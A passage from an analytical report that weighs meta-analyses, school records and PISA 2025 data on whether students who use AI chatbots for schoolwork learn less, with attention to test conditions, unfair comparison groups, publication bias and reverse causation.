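|---|---|---|
| Essay revision | Yes | 0.90 |
| Programming project | Yes | 0.70 |
| Mathematics exam | No | 0.05 |
| Vocabulary test | No | −0.05 |

The average is (0.90 + 0.70 + 0.05 − 0.05) / 4 = 0.40, a medium effect. But the first two studies average 0.80 and the last two average zero, so 0.40 is not typical of either pair. Adding two more essay studies with effects of 0.80 would raise the average to 0.53 without adding any evidence about what students can do alone.

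### What the large reviews pooled

The best-known review that has not been retracted is *Does ChatGPT enhance student learning?* by Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2025). They reviewed 69 studies, included 62 of them in a meta-analysis, and reported an average effect of 0.70 on "academic performance".

*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* (2026) pools 132 effect sizes from 36 studies of university students. It uses a three-level meta-analysis, which allows for effects from the same study being related. The average effect is 0.50, but 88 of the 132 effects come from students' ratings of themselves, such as their motivation and confidence. The category closest to learning, "attainments", averages 0.36 across 23 effects, but it includes writing scores as well as exam results.

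A third review reported the largest effect of the three. Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan of Hangzhou Normal University (not the researchers who ran the tutoring and essay experiments described earlier) pooled 51 studies in 2025 and found an average effect of 0.87 on "learning performance". They recommended using ChatGPT widely in schools. Other researchers had cited the paper more than 500 times, according to Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted* (2026).

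The journal's editor retracted the paper on 22 April 2026, citing "discrepancies in the meta-analysis". 404 Media's *'Nature' Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education* attributes the retraction to *Nature*, but the paper appeared in *Humanities & Social Sciences Communications*, another journal from the same publisher.

Critics had found problems long before that. *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025) About ChatGPT* describes many errors in the data that Wang and Fan took from the original studies. In *Color Me Confounded*, Lawson, Martella and colleagues (2026) found that the 51 studies included a duplicate, a retracted paper, one that did not compare a ChatGPT group with a control group, and another meta-analysis.

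Lawson and colleagues do not mention a retraction of Deng's review. But 31 of the 51 papers in Wang and Fan's review are also in Deng's, so their agreement was never independent confirmation.

### The criticism behind the OECD's chapter

In chapter 2 of the OECD report, Gašević and Yan rely on two critiques of Deng's review, both of which Gašević co-wrote. In the first, Yan and colleagues point out that Deng and colleagues set out to study learning but measured performance. They write that the effect of 0.70 "probably reflects immediate task success rather than learning". They do not say how many of the pooled studies let students use ChatGPT in the final test.

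Weidlich, Gašević and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT in education*, set three requirements for attributing a learning gain to ChatGPT. Researchers have to describe exactly what students did with it, describe what the control group did, and use a valid measure of learning. Weidlich and colleagues checked some of the experiments in Deng's review and found that only a small minority met all three requirements. They conclude that the review's average gain could be too high or too low.

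The second requirement matters because a chatbot often comes with extra teaching or feedback, as in the Nigerian trial. If one class gets ChatGPT's comments on its drafts, the other class needs comments too. *How does artificial intelligence compare to human feedback* (Kaliisa, Misiejuk and colleagues, 2025) pooled 41 studies comparing AI feedback with human feedback. The average effect on learning performance was 0.25 in favour of AI, with a plausible range from −0.11 to 0.60. This comparison is much more demanding, since equalling a teacher's feedback would be a good result for a chatbot.

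### How often did students have ChatGPT in the test?

Lawson and colleagues, including Weidlich, recorded how each study in Deng's meta-analysis measured learning. The 62 studies contain 63 comparisons between a ChatGPT group and a control group.

| How the study measured learning | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Scored test or task without ChatGPT | 41 |
| Scored test or task with ChatGPT available | 7 |
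| No direct measure, for example only students' own ratings | 14 |
| Too little information to tell | 1 |

In one of the seven comparisons, students used ChatGPT to translate a text in the final test while the control group translated it by hand. Such a result provides almost no evidence about learning, but seven comparisons are too few to explain Deng's average. If all 48 scored comparisons had equal weight and the 41 without ChatGPT averaged zero, the other seven would need an average effect of 4.8 to produce an overall average of 0.70, and effects that large are very rare in education. Yan and colleagues are therefore probably wrong that the average mainly reflects work done with AI, unless many studies failed to report that students had it.

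Of the 41 comparisons in which students took the test without ChatGPT, 27 found that the ChatGPT group did significantly better, two found that it did significantly worse, and nine found no significant difference. The other three were mixed or inconclusive. Taken at face value, these results contradict the OECD's warning.

Lawson and colleagues give a strong reason to be cautious about this result. They checked whether both groups in each comparison were taught in similar ways, had equal practice at the kind of task in the test, and had equal time. Only one of the 27 favourable comparisons clearly met all three conditions. Eleven clearly failed at least one, and the other 15 gave too little information to tell. Teaching methods clearly differed in 19 of the full set of 63 comparisons, and 18 of those differences favoured the ChatGPT group.

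A study with missing information may still have made a fair comparison. When Lawson and colleagues assumed that such studies were fair, 43 of the 63 passed. But nearly all the unfair comparisons they could identify favored AI, so the average gain is more likely to be too high than too low. Unfair comparison groups seem to be a bigger problem in this research than the use of AI in tests.

### Reviews that separate the outcomes

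In programming, access to AI during the test matters a great deal. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled exam results from ten studies with 1,069 participants. In three of the studies, students who had learned with AI could also use it in the exam.

| Exam | Average effect size | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
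| AI allowed | 0.76 | 0.24 to 1.28 |
| AI not allowed | −0.06 | −0.36 to 0.24 |
| All studies together | 0.14 | −0.18 to 0.47 |

These results closely resemble the four-study example. Whether students could use AI in the exam accounted for about 45% of the variation between studies, and none of the other differences that Maier and colleagues examined explained a significant share. However, this comparison is between separate studies, which may also have differed in other ways.

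The results support the OECD's weaker claim, that assisted work overstates what students can do alone, but not its stronger claim, that students learn less with AI. The average effect on exams taken without AI is close to zero, and its range includes both a modest gain and a medium loss. Six of the ten studies were also not true experiments.

In the review of higher education, the average effect was 0.55 on standardised tests, 0.51 on students' own ratings and 0.44 on experts' ratings, and the type of measure made no significant difference. This seems to be evidence against the idea that large effects come only from polished work or overconfident students, because tests should then have shown smaller effects.

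But the categories describe who or what produced the score, not whether students had AI when they did the work. An expert rating could be for an essay written with ChatGPT or without it. The researchers did not record which, so their result cannot resolve Yan and colleagues' criticism. Only 20 of the effects came from standardised tests, and the plausible range for those is wide, from 0.25 to 0.85.

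### The best case for a real gain

The strongest reply to the critics is *LLAMA LIMA*, a "living" meta-analysis in mathematics that Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues (2026) update every two months. If a study had several control groups, they use the one whose activities were most similar to the AI group's. They exclude studies with implausible data if the study's researchers do not respond to their questions. The November 2026 version covers 37 studies and 6,061 participants, and the average effect on mathematics performance is 0.52.

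The gains did not seem to fade. The average effect was 0.51 on immediate tests and 0.72 on delayed ones, though only three studies had a delayed test. Longer programmes also had larger effects. The effect was 0.39 for one hour of sessions and rose by about 0.14 each time the hours doubled. This is some evidence that AI's benefits are not limited to very short experiments.

The teacher's role seems to matter more. The average effect was 0.68 in studies where a teacher taught both groups and one group also had AI, but 0.09 in the four studies where AI replaced the teacher. This is consistent with the OECD's view that chatbots work better as part of planned teaching.

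Most of the studies used AI adapted to improve its mathematics or teaching, so the average of 0.52 is mainly evidence about the OECD's positive claim rather than its warning about ordinary chatbots. But the average was about the same with unadapted AI (0.54) as with adapted AI (0.51). As in the individual trials, there is little sign that an educational tool is better in itself.

Strohmaier and colleagues warn that such comparisons do not establish cause, because studies that differ in one respect usually differ in others. The average was lower in trials that randomly assigned individual students (0.35) than in studies without random assignment (0.54), although the evidence for a real difference is inconclusive. Strohmaier and colleagues also do not compare results from tests that students took with AI and tests they took without it. Pupils usually take mathematics tests without a chatbot,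 but a reader cannot tell from the average whether all of these pupils did.

### Results that nobody published

Publication bias can also make averages too high. Researchers and journals are more likely to publish a study that finds a gain than one that finds none, so reviewers never see some of the disappointing results. Statisticians look for signs of this, such as small studies with unusually large effects, and estimate what the average would be with the missing results included.

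Six days after Wang and Fan's paper appeared, František Bartoš and two colleagues published a reanalysis of its data. According to Strohmaier and colleagues, correcting for publication bias reduced the average to 0.37. The title of the reanalysis says there was "no evidence" of an effect, presumably because the corrected estimate was so uncertain.

In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, Bartoš and colleagues (2026) then applied the same kind of correction to 1,840 effect sizes from 67 meta-analyses. The average fell to 0.20, about a third of its uncorrected size. These studies cover older kinds of AI as well as chatbots, but the effects were similar before and after 2023.

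They also estimate that the true effect in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from −1.5 to 1.9. When results vary this much, a school could learn very little from even a correct average about what to expect from a particular tool.

In mathematics, however, Strohmaier and colleagues found weak evidence against publication bias. Correcting for it only reduced their average from 0.52 to 0.50, but the plausible range for the corrected average extends down to zero.

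### What a review would have to record

To answer the OECD's question, reviewers would have to record whether students had AI help for each result rather than for each study, because one study can contain both assisted and unassisted results. For GPT Base in the Turkish trial, a reviewer could enter the gain in practice, the loss in the exam, or their average of about 0.15, and describe any of these as the effect of ChatGPT on mathematics performance.

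The table shows what reviewers would need to record, using two experiments that measured both kinds of outcome.

| What to record | Turkish trial, GPT Base | Contractor and Reyes |
|---|---|---|
| Results with AI available | Practice grades: +0.48 | First essay: +0.34 |
| Results without AI | Exam: −0.19 | Tests: +0.28 and +0.21; second essay: +0.24 |
| Time between practice and unassisted test | Same session | Minutes, then about a week |
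| Similarity of test to practice | Matching problems | Same topic, with new questions |
| What students mostly used AI for | Getting answers | Explaining concepts |
| What the comparison group did | Same problems with books and notes | Same reading and essay with web search |
| How researchers assigned AI | At random, by class | At random, by room and time slot |

Reviewers could then average the assisted and unassisted results separately. The unassisted average would show whether students who practise with AI learn more or less than those who practise without it. Reviewers would need to calculate that average separately for immediate and delayed tests, and for chatbots that give answers and those that withhold them.

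The second average would be of each study's assisted effect minus its unassisted effect, which shows how far work done with AI overstates AI's benefit to learning. This difference is 0.67 for GPT Base. For Contractor and Reyes, it is 0.13 if the first essay is compared with the later test. Maier and colleagues could not calculate it for programming because they took only one learning result from each study, choosing the final exam over any earlier one.

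## School records and international test data: what happens outside experiments

Most experiments last a few hours or weeks and have students use a chatbot on tasks that researchers chose. Outside experiments, students decide for themselves when to use a chatbot and what to ask it, and many have done so for years. Surveys, school records and international tests cover this kind of use. But students weren't randomly assigned to use AI, so users and non-users may have differed from the start.

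If daily chatbot users have low grades, the chatbot may have lowered them, or students with low grades may be more likely to ask a chatbot for help, which would be reverse causation. Something else could also cause both the chatbot use and the low grades. A student with an evening job might use a chatbot to save time, and do badly in exams because she has little time to study.

### Busy students and ChatGPT

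The survey evidence the OECD cited in January has this problem. Abbas and colleagues (2024) developed an eight-question scale of ChatGPT use with 165 university students, then surveyed 494 students in three rounds. The 494 were in Pakistan, according to beSpacific's *Using ChatGPT for homework is correlated with memory loss and bad grades*. Students who used ChatGPT more also procrastinated more, reported more memory loss and had lower academic results. The researchers did not test anyone's memory, so "memory loss" means students said they felt forgetful.

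Students with heavier workloads used ChatGPT more, and the workloads themselves could explain all three problems. A student with five deadlines in one week will put off some of the work, forget things and get lower marks, and she may also use ChatGPT to keep up.

Procrastination could also come before ChatGPT use, since students who tend to put off work may be more inclined to use it, according to PsyPost's *ChatGPT linked to declining academic performance and memory loss in new study*. A student who starts an essay the night before it is due has an obvious reason to use ChatGPT. Weak grades could have the same effect, since a student who did not follow the lectures has more to ask about.

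Surveying students in several rounds doesn't solve this by itself, because those who procrastinate in one round probably did so in earlier rounds too. Researchers would need to measure students' habits and grades before they start using ChatGPT and again afterward. Abbas told PsyPost that experiments were a long-term goal.

### Word problems and graph problems

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem by comparing different types of exercises rather than different types of students. The researchers used records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform with more than four million students a year. The publisher McGraw Hill owns ALEKS and employs four of the five researchers.

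Some ALEKS exercises are word problems, for example about speeds or mixtures. Because these are all text, a student can paste one into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds. Others require students to read a graph and change it on the screen, which is much harder to do with a chatbot. If students began using chatbots for their exercises after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the time they spent on word problems should have fallen compared with graph problems. A new curriculum or a weaker year group would be more likely to affect both. ALEKS did not add AI help of its own.

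The researchers analysed 3.2 million practice records from 2015 to 2025. Before ChatGPT, high school and college students were becoming slightly slower at word problems compared with graph problems. Afterwards the trend reversed, and the gap grew with each quarter. The table shows the estimated change after 11 quarters.

| Level | Time on word problems, compared with graph problems | Plausible range |
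|---|---|---|
| Grade 5 | −1% | −9% to +7% |
| Middle school | −9% | −15% to −3% |
| High school | −31% | −37% to −25% |
| College algebra | −27% | −34% to −19% |

The time students spent on graph problems stayed about the same. According to FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI*, the researchers believe that some students now spend only seconds on a word problem, which lowers the average time. The youngest pupils may have changed little because they do less work on their own.

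Rismanchian and colleagues then looked at 12.2 million answers to the ALEKS placement test, which more than 400 American colleges use to decide which mathematics course new students can take. Some students take it under supervision and others take it unsupervised at home. In unsupervised tests, time spent on word problems fell by 12% compared with graph problems. It did not change in supervised tests, so students had not simply become quicker at word problems. This is convincing evidence that many students use AI to answer word problems when they are unsupervised.

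### Did students know less afterwards?

There is less evidence about learning. After a first placement test, students can practise in ALEKS and take the test again. The software chooses most questions to suit the student, which would distort a comparison over time. The researchers therefore used only the one question in 30 that it assigns at random. This left 6,698 answers from supervised tests between 2020 and 2025.

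Compared with graph problems, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by an estimated 25% over 11 quarters in those tests, but rose by 85% in unsupervised tests. Students therefore seemed to know more when they could use AI and less when they could not, which is the gap the OECD describes.

A 25% fall in the odds of a right answer lowers the share of right answers by less than 25%. Odds compare right answers with wrong ones, so a student who gets 80% right has odds of 4 to 1. Reducing these by a quarter gives 3 to 1, or 75% right. A fall from about 80% to 60%, which FutureEd describes as a 25% reduction in the odds, would be a reduction of more than 60%.

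The estimate is also uncertain, with a plausible range from 2% to 44%. The researchers assumed that the loss grew steadily after ChatGPT's release. When they instead assumed a single drop, the estimated loss was 18% and just missed statistical significance.

Blaming AI for the loss is justified only if results on the two kinds of problem would otherwise have moved together. As far as the researchers could tell, they did so before ChatGPT, but these test data begin only in 2020, so the comparison period is little more than two years, during the pandemic.

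Readers also have to assume that AI use during practice lowered the later scores. Rismanchian and colleagues could not see who used AI, and the practice records and placement tests come from different groups of students, so the researchers cannot show that a particular student copied answers during practice and then failed the test.

Their main argument is that only AI explains why scores rose on unsupervised tests and fell on supervised ones. But the rise shows only that students used AI during unsupervised tests. The fall on supervised tests could have a separate cause that affects word problems more than graphs, such as weaker reading. American 15-year-olds scored 14 points lower in reading in 2025 than in 2022, but only 2 points lower in mathematics (Schleicher, 2026, *PISA 2025*). Most of these students are too young to be in the placement data, so this is only a possibility. Copying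 during practice is still the simpler explanation, because it accounts for both the shorter practice times and the lower scores.

### Homework and exams in a Chinese county

In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (2026), Strömberg of Stockholm University and Lei and Wu of the University of Hong Kong studied 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12, about 90% of the secondary students in one county in central China. They had records for individual students, including when each one said they had started using AI.

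In June 2025, the local education authority asked the students when they had first used generative AI. About 80% had used it by then, most often through Chinese chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek. The researchers combined these answers with records of homework, monthly closed-book exams and entrance exams going back to September 2022.

They used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares changes instead of levels. Suppose students who start using AI in March average 100 beforehand and 82 six months later. Over the same months, students who never use AI go from 100 to 102. The estimated effect is (82 − 100) − (102 − 100) = −20. If harder exams lower both groups' scores equally, the estimate stays the same.

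| Outcome | Estimated effect of starting to use AI | Time since first use |
|---|---|---|
| Homework scores | +18% | 6 to 10 months |
| Time per homework assignment | −19 minutes, from about 64 | 6 to 10 months |
| Monthly exams | −20% | 6 to 10 months |
| High school entrance exam | −24% | 2 years or more |
| College entrance exam | −18% | 2 years or more |

The percentages are relative to the average score of students who were not yet using AI. Losses in the monthly exams were largest in social science subjects (27%) and smallest in Chinese (9%). Students who had done well before using AI lost more than weaker students.

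Some accounts exaggerate these results. *The 50 Percent Problem*, an essay that uses data supplied by Strömberg, treats the 24% and 18% losses as the overall fall in students' performance. Those losses apply only to students who had used AI for at least two years, while the average loss across all AI users was about 7% in each entrance exam. The essay also says that half of all students had stopped doing their own homework. The researchers inferred this only about half of the students who had used AI for more than five months, based on how quickly students finished.

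This inference is reasonable because students who did not use AI almost always needed at least 50 minutes for an assignment, while 81% of those who had used it for more than five months took less. These faster users got high homework scores and low exam scores, which is consistent with copying answers. AI users who still spent 50 to 65 minutes did about as well in exams as non-users who took equally long. But students chose how long to spend, so making the faster users work longer would not necessarily restore their exam scores.

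### Could falling grades have come first?

Strömberg and colleagues found that students' scores did not drop before they started using AI. A drop would be expected if falling grades had led them to use it. Before their first use, they scored almost the same as students who never used AI, and the two groups' scores moved in parallel. This is much better evidence against reverse causation than a survey can provide.

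An outside event could still push a student towards AI and lower her grades at the same time. Gabriel Demombynes, in the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, gives the example of parents leaving home to work elsewhere. Strömberg and colleagues reply that only five students lost more than 20% in six months while not using AI, even though most students were non-users in 2022 and 2023. Demombynes accepts that such events probably played a very minor part. Because 80% of students were using AI by the end, these events would have to be implausibly common to explain an average loss of this size.

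The dates of first use are a bigger problem. Students reported them from memory, up to nearly three years later. Teachers told them to check when they had registered for their AI tools, but the researchers do not know whether the students did. If some students gave the month when their schoolwork began to suffer, their scores would seem to fall just after they started using AI, whatever the real cause.

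The earliest reported start dates are especially hard to explain. The researchers estimate losses for students who said they started in September or October 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT and well before Doubao came out in August 2023. Yet these students' exam scores had apparently fallen by around 25% within five months, compared with 16% for students who started in January 2025 with much better chatbots. The researchers suggest that students or teachers may have adapted to AI over time, but this does not explain what the first group could have used. If those students had the date wrong, something else must have caused the fall. The two-year results for the entrance exams also depend on students who reported starting by June 2023, when few did.

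### How large is a 20% loss?

The loss on monthly exams equals 1.4 standard deviations, which Demombynes calls extraordinarily large for education research. A loss that size would move a middle-ranked student below about 92% of students. Strömberg and colleagues explain that averages over seven to nine subjects vary less from student to student than scores in one subject, which makes the effect size larger. For mathematics alone, the loss is 0.84 standard deviations.

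That is still more than four times the loss with GPT Base in the Turkish trial (−0.19). Strömberg and colleagues describe their results as similar in magnitude to earlier ones, but only the percentages are similar, and the percentage in the Turkish trial looked large because grades there were low.

We should expect some difference, because several years of copied homework could do more damage than one practice session. Strömberg and colleagues found that the loss grew over about six months, perhaps because students who had not learned one topic struggled with the next. But the drop in homework time was only 5 to 6% of students' weekly study time. That could explain a 20% loss in exams only if students were also copying other schoolwork, learning less in class, or both.

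### PISA 2025

The widest evidence comes from the 2025 round of PISA, the OECD's own test, with data from more than 760,000 15-year-olds in 91 countries and economies. Students reported separately how often they used AI chatbots for schoolwork to draft texts, to summarise texts they had to read, to do preliminary research on a new topic and, more generally, "to help me learn".

Students who never or almost never used AI to draft writing assignments averaged 509 points in science, and those who did so every day or almost every day averaged 481, according to The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026). These scores are adjusted for social background. The 28-point gap equals about 1.4 years of learning by Schleicher's rule of thumb that 20 points equal a year. The PISA scale has a standard deviation of roughly 100 points, so the effect size is about 0.3.

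Social background is unlikely to explain the gap. *Student school life and beyond*, the OECD chapter that reports these results, says that frequent AI users tend to come from more advantaged families and students who use no AI from less advantaged ones. Adjusting for background may therefore have made the gap larger.

The pattern depends on what students used AI for:

| Purpose | How non-users did | Differences among users |
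|---|---|---|
| Drafting texts | Better than users | Moderate users only slightly ahead of the others |
| Summarising texts and preliminary research | Better than users | Moderate users ahead of both rare and daily users |
| "To help me learn" | About the same as weekly users | Weekly users ahead of both rarer and daily users |

For the specific tasks, the OECD defines moderate use as between once a month and twice a week. According to its *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)*, 46% of students in OECD member countries use AI to help with learning at least once a week.

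AI use may not explain the whole gap. Students who used AI once or twice a year to summarise a text scored lower than both non-users and moderate users. Two summaries a year cannot noticeably reduce what someone knows about science, so these students must have differed from the others in some other way. The same could be true of daily users.

### Lessons in judging AI answers

About six in ten students said their lessons had included assessing the quality of information from AI. Among these students, those who used AI at least weekly to help them learn scored slightly higher than those who used it less often or not at all. The OECD takes this as a sign that teaching students to be critical of AI has potential.

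However, the OECD reports in a footnote to the same chapter that students who had assessed AI information in lessons did not score higher on average after it accounted for the social background of students and schools. Advantaged students were more likely to have had such lessons, which may explain much of the apparent benefit. Schleicher repeats the positive result and mentions the unequal access, but leaves out the adjusted result.

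### The OECD's warning about cause

The OECD says its results do not necessarily mean that AI lowers science scores, and may reflect "a complex mix of who adopts AI and how they use it". Schleicher says causation could run the other way, for example if struggling students are more likely to rely on AI. PISA tests each student only once, so the OECD cannot check whether daily users were behind before they had chatbots.

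Differences between countries give another reason for caution. Students who used AI at least weekly to draft texts scored 29 points lower than their classmates in Canada and 36 points lower in New Zealand, but 24 points higher in Thailand and 21 points higher in Macao. Students may use chatbots differently in these places, or stronger students may use them most in some countries and weaker students in others. The PISA data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

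Not everyone heeded the warning. Hong wrote that PISA had found AI "has led to" a decline in skills and test scores, although the article later quotes the OECD's caution. The OECD (2026) was itself less careful in its press release, where it said that PISA "shows" students should use AI in moderation. That advice may be sensible, but it assumes that daily users would do better if they cut down.

PISA also provides a rough check on the Chinese results. Strömberg and colleagues estimate that by June 2025 AI had lowered the average monthly exam score in the county they studied by 9.9%. Relative to the spread of scores in a single subject such as mathematics, this is nearly 0.4 standard deviations, or almost 40 PISA points. Across OECD countries, 86% of students had used AI for schoolwork by 2025, but average scores since 2022 had fallen by only 3 points in science, 9 in mathematics and 14 in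 reading, where scores were already falling before ChatGPT existed.

The comparison is loose because PISA tests how students apply knowledge rather than what they have just studied, and students elsewhere may use AI less for homework. Still, losses as large as those in the Chinese study can't have been typical of OECD countries unless something else raised scores at the same time.

### Which designs deal with reverse causation?

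| Study | What the researchers compared | Could poor results have led to AI use? | Main remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbas and colleagues | Students who used ChatGPT more or less | Yes | Workload, habits and earlier grades |
| OECD, PISA 2025 | Students who used AI more or less often | Yes | Earlier ability and motivation |
| Strömberg and colleagues | Changes in scores after students started using AI | Only through a sudden event at about the same time | Reported starting dates and the size of the loss |
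| Rismanchian and colleagues | Word and graph problems before and after ChatGPT | Very unlikely | Whether AI use in practice caused the lower scores |

Rismanchian and colleagues make the strongest case against reverse causation, because students' grades did not affect when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Strömberg and colleagues also make a good case if the starting dates are right. The other two studies offer almost no evidence against it. PISA's large number of students makes its averages precise, but it would not remove the bias if weaker students use AI more.

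The PISA results also cover only half of the OECD's January finding. They do not include marks for work students did with AI, so they cannot show that the quality of that work hid a lack of learning. The Chinese and ALEKS studies measured both assisted and unassisted results, which moved in opposite directions in each study.

These data fit the January finding but don't confirm it. The ALEKS records come closest, making it very likely that the copying seen in experiments is also common in everyday practice and providing moderate evidence that students learn less as a result. The Chinese study would be stronger evidence of harm if other researchers found similar losses using AI companies' own records of when students began using AI. The PISA results would look much the same whether AI harmed daily users or weaker students used it more.
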